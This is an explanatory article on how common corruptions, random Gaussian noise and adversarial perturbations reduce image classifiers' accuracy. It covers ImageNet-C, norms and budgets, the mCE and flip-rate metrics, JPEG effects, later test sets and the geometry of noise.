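# Input perturbations that degrade deep network predictions: common corruptions, random Gaussian noise and adversarial examples

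## What is an input perturbation, and how do the three kinds differ?

An input perturbation is a change to a model's input that leaves the correct answer the same. Such changes often cause deep neural networks to misclassify photographs. A network may correctly name the object in a sharp photograph but misname it after a little blur or noise, although a person would still recognise it at once. Researchers distinguish three kinds of perturbation. Common corruptions are degradations that occur without an attacker, such as blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression artefacts. Random Gaussian noise is an independent, normally distributed random number, with standard deviation σ (sigma), added to every pixel value. Adversarial perturbations are small changes computed to make a particular network err, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Gaussian noise is also on the standard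 list of common corruptions, because camera sensors produce something like it in low light.

Research on adversarial examples in deep networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which used optimisation to find hardly perceptible changes that made an image classifier fail. One classifier of handwritten digits still got 51% right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but got none right under the much smaller computed changes. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four networks on 10,000 photographs with ordinary defects: blur, noise, low contrast and two types of compression. One network recognised a Persian cat in the original photograph and under JPEG compression, but answered "toy poodle" after blurring and "chow-chow" after Gaussian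 noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, fixed a shared set of 15 corruption types at five levels of severity, partly to keep researchers from picking the distortions that suited their results. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) put adversarial and corruption results on one public leaderboard. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta, which turn images into lists of features for other programs to use, and found them generally not robust to nine common edits such as changes of brightness and contrast.

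### Images as numbers, answers as probabilities

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and ordinary files store each value in 8 bits as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1, which makes one step of brightness 1/255, or about 0.004. An 8-bit file discards anything finer than that step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the step.

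Most of the measurements come from two collections of labelled images. CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Most robustness research on ImageNet uses the version from a yearly competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has more than a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each labelled with one of 1,000 object categories. Networks commonly take these photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

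A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one score for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so that they can serve as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_m}}$$

If the scores for cat, dog and frog are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, here cat, and that probability is its confidence. Doubling all three scores would keep their order but raise the confidence to 0.87. Confidence therefore reflects how far apart the scores are, and high confidence does not guarantee that the answer is right.

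Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images for which a network predicts the correct label. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses reference models, trained in the ordinary way, that reach a clean accuracy of 99.44% on CIFAR-10 and 93.58% on ImageNet.

### The size of a change

Subtracting the original image from the changed one, value by value, gives a list of differences $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n)$. A norm condenses this list into one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual choices. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, and the l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length:

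$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}$$

Another measure, l0, counts the pixels that differ. The budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest size an adversarial perturbation may have under the chosen norm. Croce and colleagues use l-infinity budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an l2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. With the 8/255 budget, an attacker may raise or lower every value in the image by up to eight brightness steps.

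An l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows only a small change to each value, but all the values can change at once. The longest change permitted by a budget of ε moves each of the n values by the full ε, so its l2 length is √(nε²) = ε√n. For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this length is about 1.74. For ImageNet, with n = 150,528 and ε = 4/255, it is about 6.1. The ImageNet budget is half as large for each value, but it allows a change three and a half times as long because the image has 49 times as many values.

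Results under one norm do not carry over to another because neither set of permitted changes contains the other. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 could use all of it to move a single value across half of its range, which an l-infinity budget of 8/255 forbids. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the same l2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3 brightness steps per value, while the l-infinity budget allows eight.

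Gaussian noise has no fixed maximum, but in a space with many dimensions its length is quite predictable. The squared value at each position averages σ², so the length of the whole perturbation is close to σ√n. With σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, that is about 5.54, more than three times the longest change the 8/255 budget allows. The random noise in these experiments is therefore often much larger than the adversarial changes, which matters when comparing the damage they do.

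Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but it can change the pixel values a lot near sharp edges. Norms capture fog and blur just as badly, and Hendrycks and Dietterich grade the severity of each corruption from 1 to 5, with no common measure of size across corruptions.

### The error set and the correct label

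An image with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, and a perturbation moves that point. The decision boundary is the surface in this space where the network's predicted class changes. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues define the error set as all inputs the network gets wrong, and use it to describe both kinds of robustness. Robustness to random noise is the probability that a noisy image falls outside the error set. The network is robust to an attacker if the nearest point of the error set is farther from the clean image than ε, the largest perturbation allowed.

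To say that a network is wrong about a changed image, one needs a correct label for that image. Researchers rarely collect a new label and instead assume that the original still applies, which Ford and colleagues state as a condition of their analysis. The assumption is reasonable for tiny changes, and Croce and colleagues rely on perturbation budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same. It becomes doubtful as changes grow, as with the noisy digits that a person could hardly read.

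Adversarial perturbations can also make an image's original label wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 adversarial CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had misclassified. Using human raters and the language model GPT-4, the study judged 727 of them invalid. In some, the original object was no longer perceptible, and in others the attack had added something from a different class. The network's answer on such images may be better than the original label, so 100% robust accuracy would not be a sensible target.

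### Average case and worst case

| | Common corruptions | Random Gaussian noise | Adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change comes from | Weather, the camera or file processing | Chance | Someone who computes it |
| Does it depend on the network? | No | No | Yes, though it often works on other networks too |
| Unit of strength | Severity, 1 to 5 | Standard deviation σ | Budget ε under a norm |
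| Measure of performance | Average over corruption types, severities and images | Average over random draws and images | Worst case within the budget, image by image |

The last row has the largest effect on how to read a published number. Write $f(x)$ for the network's answer on image $x$, $y$ for the correct label, $D$ for the distribution of labelled images and $C$ for a set of corruptions. Corrupted accuracy, in the form that Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed, is

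$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big]$$

Researchers apply each corruption to every test image, record the share of correct answers, and average over corruptions. For Gaussian noise, $c(x)$ is the image plus a fresh random draw. Hendrycks and Dietterich meant the average to reflect how often each corruption occurs in the world, but nobody has those frequencies for cameras in general, and benchmarks weight all types and severities equally. Some researchers average over the 15 main types, while *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) averages over 19, so two figures with the same name may cover different sets of corruptions.

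Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a mean corruption error. For each corruption they add up the network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. They then average over the 15 types. A score of 100 matches AlexNet, and lower is better.

Robust accuracy replaces the average over changes with the worst change:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

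An image counts as correct only if no permitted change makes the network err, and the attacker may choose a different change for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any one δ produces across the whole distribution. Read literally, their formula describes a single change shared by all images, and so a much weaker attacker. The leaderboards use the image-by-image definition of Croce and colleagues.

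If a network misclassifies one in a thousand noisy copies of a photograph, that photograph contributes 0.999 to accuracy under noise. It contributes 0 to robust accuracy if any perturbation within the adversarial budget causes an error, however rare such errors are among random perturbations. A corrupted accuracy of 60% therefore means something very different from a robust accuracy of 60%.

Which of the two matters more depends on the use. Dodge and Karam thought that carefully chosen noise was unlikely to occur in practice, which is reasonable for a camera in fog. Carlini and Wagner were concerned with security. If an attacker can slightly alter a malicious program so that a malware classifier labels it harmless, an average over random alterations is irrelevant.

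Robust accuracy is also harder to measure than corrupted accuracy, which needs only a run over a fixed set of images. Finding the worst change exactly is computationally intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Attacks can miss harmful changes, so the result is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to make the figures comparable. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the robust models in *VanillaBench* have robust accuracies between 26% and 64%. Their clean accuracies are between 50% and 84%, all below that of the ordinary reference model.

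Researchers make the same distinctions in speech recognition. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests transcription systems under 114 perturbations, including recorded background noise, Gaussian white noise and adversarial attacks. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) compares Gaussian noise, babble and a competing speaker with adversarial changes at matched loudness.

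## Which common corruptions are there, and how much accuracy does each cost?

The standard list of common corruptions comes from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019. They applied 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, which are not used for training. This produced 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images. They also released smaller versions, including CIFAR-10-C. They ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because accuracy on corruptions seen in training doesn't show how well a network handles unfamiliar ones. For tuning, they supply four extra types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changes in colour saturation. Researchers who average over 19 corruptions have usually added these four to the main 15.

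### Noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions

The three noise corruptions imitate faults in recording an image. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a photograph taken in low light. Shot noise, also called Poisson noise, arises because light comes in discrete particles, and the number that reach each pixel varies slightly at random. Impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, pushes scattered pixel values to their extremes, as bit errors can.

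Blur comes in four types. Defocus blur occurs when the camera is out of focus, and the program imitates it by spreading each pixel over a small disc. Glass blur looks like the view through a frosted window, and the program produces it by swapping nearby pixels at random. Motion blur smears the image in one direction, as when the camera moves quickly. Zoom blur occurs when the camera moves quickly towards an object, and the program imitates it by averaging copies of the photograph at increasing magnifications.

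The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness. Snow adds white flakes that hide parts of the scene. Frost overlays ice crystals, like those on a cold lens or window. Fog uses the diamond-square algorithm, which repeatedly subdivides a grid and adds random offsets, to generate a new cloud-like pattern for each photograph. Brightness simulates changes in daylight intensity.

The digital group is the most varied. Low contrast pulls all pixel values towards their average. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Pixelation comes from enlarging a low-resolution picture, and JPEG compression discards fine detail to save space, leaving visible blocks and ripples.

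These four groups mix causes with appearances. Contrast, for example, is classed with the digital corruptions, though it often depends on the light in the scene. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) labels each degradation by the stage of the imaging process that mainly produces it and by its main visible effect, and the combinations form 12 groups. The four stages are the environment, the sensor and its optics, the processing that turns sensor readings into a stored image, and the transfer of data through the system.

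In this scheme, noise and blur from ImageNet-C belong to the sensor and optics, while fog, frost and snow belong to the environment. Pixelation, JPEG compression, contrast and elastic distortion belong to processing. Becker and colleagues move brightness from the weather group to an illumination and exposure group, which they attribute mainly to processing. None of the ImageNet-C corruptions represents a transfer fault, so they add 16 camera and system failures from earlier work, including a broken sensor, memory errors and a damaged data cable.

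Defocus, motion and a camera's own smoothing filter can all blur a picture, but defocus depends on distance and aperture, while motion blur depends on movement during the exposure. A network that handles one kind of blur may still fail on another. The labels are conventions, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, and some degradations have more than one cause.

### What the five severities mean

Accuracy can fall very unevenly from one severity to the next. Ford and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image classifier from Google with a clean accuracy of about 76%. As the severity of contrast reduction rose from 1 to 5, the model's accuracy fell from 68% to 63%, 54%, 31% and 10%. With fog, it fell from 67% to 64%, 60%, 58% and 51%. An average over severities doesn't show how much more sharply accuracy fell with reduced contrast than with fog.

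The same severity level also changes images by very different amounts, depending on the corruption. Becker and colleagues applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio at each level. Converted to a typical change per pixel value, their severity 5 results are roughly 86 on the 0–255 scale for brightness, 75 for Gaussian noise and only 23 for glass blur. Yet glass blur reduces networks' accuracy far more than brightness does, so the size of the pixel change is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

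A higher severity level does not always change the pixel values more. In the same measurements, frost changed them slightly more at severity 3 than at severity 5, and the elastic transformation changed them almost twice as much at severity 2 as at severity 5. Corruptions with the same name can also differ in strength between programs. At severity 1, ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur visibly softens the picture, while a Gaussian blur designed for research on perceived image quality leaves it practically unchanged.

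*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses ImageNet-C images but leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the corruption often hides the object. Some errors on ImageNet-C at that level are therefore probably unavoidable.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages one corruption error for each of the 15 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure each against AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others for every network. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images the network gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

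$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Researchers write it as a percentage. A network can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate on all images, including clean ones. The relative corruption error removes that advantage by subtracting each network's clean error at every severity:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

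The following example uses invented error rates, in per cent, for two corruptions.

| Invented figures | Clean error | Severities 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fog | 40 | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 350 |
| Newer network, fog | 20 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 250 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 40 | 42, 44, 48, 52, 54 | 240 |
| Newer network, brightness | 20 | 21, 22, 24, 26, 27 | 120 |

For fog, the newer network's corruption error is 250/350, or 71.4%. Subtracting the clean error five times leaves 250 − 100 = 150 for the newer network and 350 − 200 = 150 for AlexNet, so the relative corruption error is 100%. The newer network makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog increases both networks' error by the same amount. For brightness, both measures are 50%. If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be 60.7% and the relative mCE 75%.

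### The results of 2019

ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7. Its corruption errors ranged from 57 for brightness to 89 for glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich also published AlexNet's average error for each corruption. Multiplying that by ResNet-50's corruption error gives ResNet-50's average error rate, and therefore its accuracy. The last two columns below come from this calculation and can be off by about half a point.

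| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 corruption error | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Points lost from clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 29 | 47 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 27 | 49 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 23 | 53 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 38 | 38 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 26 | 50 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 39 | 37 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 36 | 40 |
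| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 32 | 44 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 38 | 38 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 46 | 30 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 68 | 8 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 39 | 37 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 45 | 31 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 45 | 31 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 53 | 23 |

ResNet-50's accuracy averages about 39% over the 15 corruption types, roughly half its clean accuracy of 76.1%. This estimate agrees with the 39.2% that *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports for an ordinary ResNet-50. On average, noise lowers accuracy by about 50 percentage points, blur by 41, and the weather and digital groups by about 30 each.

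ResNet-50 is least accurate under impulse noise, but its corruption error is highest under glass blur. Corruption error divides a network's error rate by AlexNet's. AlexNet misclassified 92% of the images with impulse noise, so dividing by its error rate makes ResNet-50's poor result look better than it is. Corruption error is useful for comparing networks, but plain accuracy is a better measure of how harmful a corruption is.

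Successive architectures steadily lowered the mCE, from 100 for AlexNet to 93.5 for VGG-11, 84.7 for ResNet-18 and 76.7 for ResNet-50. The relative mCE did not improve on AlexNet's, which is 100 by definition. It was 123.3 for VGG-11, 103.9 for ResNet-18 and 105.0 for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images. Elastic distortion added 21 points of error to AlexNet and about 31 to ResNet-50, which gave ResNet-50 a relative error of 146.

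That conclusion depends partly on measuring the loss by subtraction. AlexNet classified only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. Under corruption, AlexNet kept about 37% of its correct answers on average and ResNet-50 kept about 51%, so by this measure ResNet-50 is more robust.

Other designs in the same study did improve on relative mCE, the stricter measure. DenseNet-121, which passes the output of each layer to many later ones, had a relative mCE of 92.8 even though its clean error was higher than ResNet-50's. ResNeXt-101, a much larger variant of ResNet, had a relative mCE of 80.1 and an mCE of 62.2.

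### ImageNet-P and the stability of predictions

Accuracy does not measure whether a network's prediction changes when the image barely changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion test for this, ImageNet-P, from sequences of more than 30 frames. It has ten types of sequence. Eight of them shift the photograph sideways one pixel at a time, gradually tilt, rotate, rescale or brighten it, or add slight motion blur, zoom blur or snow. The other two add faint Gaussian or shot noise.

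The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, in which the answer changes $k_i$ times during sequence $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so if the predicted class changes at three of them, the flip probability is 10%. In the noise sequences, frames are not derived from the ones before them, so each prediction is compared with the prediction for the clean first frame. The mean flip rate, the counterpart of the mCE, is the network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbation types.

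ResNet-18's prediction changed at 15.6% of the steps that slightly rescaled the image. ResNet-50 was more stable, with a mean flip rate of 58.0 compared with 72.8 for ResNet-18, but its prediction still changed at about one step in 20 when the photograph shifted by one pixel at a time.

The formula ignores the correct label, so a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout has a perfect score. A network can therefore be more stable than another but less accurate under corruption. For example, VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

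### The JPEG effect

Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every image has undergone two corruptions, the named one and slight compression. Researchers can avoid the compression by applying the corruption in memory, which means running the corruption program and passing the result straight to the network without saving a file.

Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on images with added Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 57% when the noise was added in memory and 10% on the published files, which are compressed. In their example, the network recognised a noisy space shuttle with 99% confidence before compression but called it a submarine with 52% confidence afterwards, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two pictures. Accuracy probably fell because the network had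 learned to handle noise that is independent from one value to the next, and compression turns such noise into faint patterns that were not in its training images.

Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 40.3% in memory to 36.6% on the files for the ordinary Inception v3, and from 67.5% to 40.3% for the noise-trained version. Training on noise therefore appears to add 27 points of accuracy in memory but less than four on the files.

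Compression also affects scores on corruptions other than noise. At the third level of contrast corruption, the ordinary network scored 54% on images corrupted in memory and 42% on the saved files. CIFAR-10-C avoids this problem because its files store pixel values without compression. An ImageNet-C score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states whether the images were corrupted in memory or loaded from the files.

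### Later test sets

Researchers who test on a fixed list of 15 corruptions may settle on training methods that happen to suit that list. In 2021 Mintun, Kirillov and Xie showed that training on some artificially altered images had raised ImageNet-C scores because the alterations resembled its corruptions. They built ImageNet-C-bar from ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the original 15. A large gain on ImageNet-C and a small one on ImageNet-C-bar suggests that a method's benefit is specific to the original corruptions.

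3D Common Corruptions, by Kar, Yeo, Atanov and Zamir (2022), contains 20 corruptions that take the geometry of the scene into account. Most ImageNet-C corruptions ignore it, although real fog thickens with distance and real defocus depends on how far away an object is. The ImageNet version of the set uses 12 of the 20 corruptions.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) added ImageNetV2-C in *Suppress and Diversify*. It applies the original 15 corruptions to a newer collection of test photographs. They compared several networks on all four sets. In the table below, lower figures are better except for clean accuracy. The "modern recipe" combines stronger image augmentation with newer optimisation practices.

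| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, C-bar | mCE, 3D | mCE, V2-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 71.4 | 86.2 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 73.2 | 83.1 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern recipe | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 | 63.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, with their method | 82.9 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 51.8 | 61.2 |

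The networks rank in the same order on every set, which is some evidence that progress on ImageNet-C did not come only from fitting its 15 corruption types. The higher errors on ImageNetV2-C show that corruption combined with a new sample of photographs is harder than either alone.

There are also corruption benchmarks for object detectors, which must draw a box around each object as well as name it. Michaelis and colleagues applied the corruptions at every severity to COCO in 2019 and called the result COCO-C. They also made corrupted versions of the Pascal VOC photographs and of Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision, which measures how well they find the objects and place the boxes, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the detector Faster R-CNN fell from 37.6 on clean COCO to 17.5 on COCO-C, and the newer YOLOv8s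 fell from 46.1 to 25.5. Elastic distortion exaggerates the loss because it moves the objects but not the reference boxes.

The name COCO-C refers to more than one test set. Becker and colleagues describe one version that applies every corruption to every image, another that applies a single corruption at one severity to each image, and a third built from simulated camera failures. Two detectors with published COCO-C scores may therefore have been tested on quite different images. Other researchers have extended corruption testing to infrared images and to 3D detectors for self-driving cars.

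### The best scores of 2025 and 2026

ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, has the lowest mCE in the table above, 50.7. Its training method keeps the first-layer filters whose output changes least under corruption and replaces the rest with altered copies of them. Given AlexNet's average error, that mCE corresponds to roughly 60% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 39% for the ordinary ResNet-50 of 2019. The method lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The best version of ResNet-50 in Yang and colleagues' study of training dynamics averages 46.5%, compared with 39.2% for the baseline. Most of the progress since 2019 has therefore come from changing the network and its training together.

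Models trained on many more images can withstand corruptions better. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's vision model with 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, was more robust on ImageNet-C than the other models compared. Scale alone does not ensure this. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Like other models, it did much worse on the three types of noise (13% to 14%) than on brightness (55%). In *Mint* (2025), a version of CLIP that adjusts itself to the incoming test images showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10-C, with 52% accuracy under impulse noise and 86% under changed brightness.

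Such averages do not always cover the same severity levels. Research on test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to the images it receives after training, often uses severity 5 alone, which gives considerably lower scores than an average over all five levels. The best of eight adaptation methods that Yang and colleagues combined with their own training reached 44.2% accuracy at severity 5.

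Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, question whether a high score on ImageNet-C still shows robustness to unfamiliar images. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have already been exposed to blur, noise and JPEG damage, and searches of one such collection, LAION-400M, quickly found examples resembling the corruptions. They tested 58 vision models on a simplified version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. The models' scores had levelled off, and average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even as severity rose.

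Their replacement uses six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small pictures, another covers it with stickers, and a third breaks it into bent vertical lines. The other three shift segments sideways as in a digital glitch, overlay geometric shapes, and apply a checkerboard of light and dark squares. A large model with 99.8% accuracy on the clean 16-class images scored 88% on the checkerboard, 45% on mosaics and 25% on stickers. After further training on the six distortions, it scored 81% on mosaics and 67% on stickers, so the distorted images still contained enough information to identify most objects.

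Li and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as evidence that the new set separates modern models better than ImageNet-C does. But the new set is less realistic, because it includes corruptions that a camera does not produce, such as mosaics of unrelated photographs. ImageNet-C is still closer to ordinary image defects such as fog and motion blur, although its corruptions are no longer unfamiliar to models trained on web data.

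## What does random Gaussian noise do to a classifier?

Noise reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than blur, weather or digital processing did. But random noise does little harm for its size, because the effects of random changes across thousands of dimensions mostly cancel out.

### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

Random errors in a photograph come from chance variation in the light, heat in the sensor, and the electronics that read the sensor out. In low light the signal is weaker, so these errors make up a larger share of it. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, study Gaussian noise partly because the sum of many small independent errors is approximately normal, whatever their sources.

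Gaussian noise adds a random number with the same standard deviation σ to every pixel, dark or bright. Shot noise replaces a pixel value x between 0 and 1 with a Poisson-distributed count of average λx, divided by λ, so its standard deviation is √(x/λ) and depends on brightness. With λ = 25, the standard deviation is 0.2 for a white pixel (x = 1) and 0.04 for a dark pixel with x = 0.04. Shot noise is therefore larger in bright areas, but larger relative to the brightness in dark ones.

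*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) uses salt-and-pepper noise, a form of impulse noise that turns each pixel black with probability ρ/2, white with probability ρ/2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Averaging neighbouring pixels reduces Gaussian and shot noise, but with impulse noise it also pulls the result towards mid-grey. Kim and colleagues point out that the median of a uniform area recovers the original value if the noise has corrupted fewer than half of its pixels.

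### The length of a noise sample

With σ = 0.1, about two thirds of pixel values change by less than 0.1 (25 brightness steps), and about one in twenty changes by more than 50 steps. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) lists the σ values of the five Gaussian noise severities in ImageNet-C as 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38.

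The squared length of a noise sample is the sum of the squares of its n random numbers. Each square has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴, so the sum has mean nσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2n), which grows more slowly than the mean. The length is therefore close to σ√n, with a standard deviation of about σ/√2 however large n is.

With σ = 0.1, the length of the noise vector in three dimensions is around 0.17 and varies by about 40% from one sample to the next. The length is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image and 38.8 for an ImageNet photograph, give or take 0.07 in both cases. Almost every noisy copy of an image therefore lies very near the surface of a sphere centred on the clean image.

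These figures ignore clipping. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so programs cut off whatever falls outside that range, which makes the actual change smaller when σ is large. Clipping probably explains why the strongest Gaussian noise changed the COCO photographs by only about 75 brightness steps per value, although a σ of 0.38 corresponds to 97.

### Random changes and aimed changes

Take the simplest classifier, one with a linear score. Let s(x) be the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

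$$s(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + b$$

The answer is right as long as s(x) is positive. Noise changes the lead by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. This is a sum of independent normal numbers, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2} = \sigma\|w\|_2$$

An attacker who changes the input by the same total length, σ√n, can make the entire change in the direction opposite to w. This reduces the lead by σ√n‖w‖, which is √n times the lead's standard deviation under random noise. The factor √n is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet.

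Random noise does less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size because its effects on the classifier's score mostly cancel. Suppose every weight on a CIFAR-10 image is +1 or −1, σ is 0.1 and the correct class leads by 20. Random noise raises the lead at about half the positions and lowers it at the others, so the total change has a standard deviation of only 5.5 and erases the lead about once in 6,500 draws. An attacker who picks the sign of each change can erase it by moving each value by only 0.0065, less than two brightness steps.

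Real networks are not linear, but random noise can be similarly harmless to them when σ is small. Ford and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.04 to one CIFAR-10 test image, a change of length 2.2, and an ordinary network misclassified only 0.21% of the noisy copies as a frog. They also used this geometry to estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example from the error rate in noise.

### Curved decision boundaries

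The linear calculation assumes a flat decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends it to curved ones. For each image, the paper compares the length of the shortest change that alters the answer with the length of the shortest such change within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The subspace is a random line through the image when m = 1, which corresponds to random noise, and the whole space when m = n, which corresponds to an ordinary adversarial attack.

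If the decision boundary is flat with normal vector w, projecting w onto a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space keeps, on average, a fraction m/n of its squared length. The shortest change within the subspace that alters the prediction is therefore about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest such change overall. If m is 1% of n, it is only about 10 times as long, so it can still be too small to notice.

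The distance to the boundary along a single random line is harder to predict, because the line may run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only far away. For two classes and a flat boundary, the median distance along the line is about 1.5√n times the shortest distance to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues' bounds guarantee only that, with 90% probability, the distance along the line is between about 0.3√n and 33√n times the shortest distance.

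The curvature of the boundary between two classes is defined by the largest ball that touches the boundary at each point and fits entirely on one side. It is one divided by the radius of the smallest such ball along the boundary, so a flat boundary, which admits balls of any size, has zero curvature. If the curvature is small enough, the factor √(n/m) still holds, with slightly wider bounds. The condition concerns boundaries between pairs of classes, so sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

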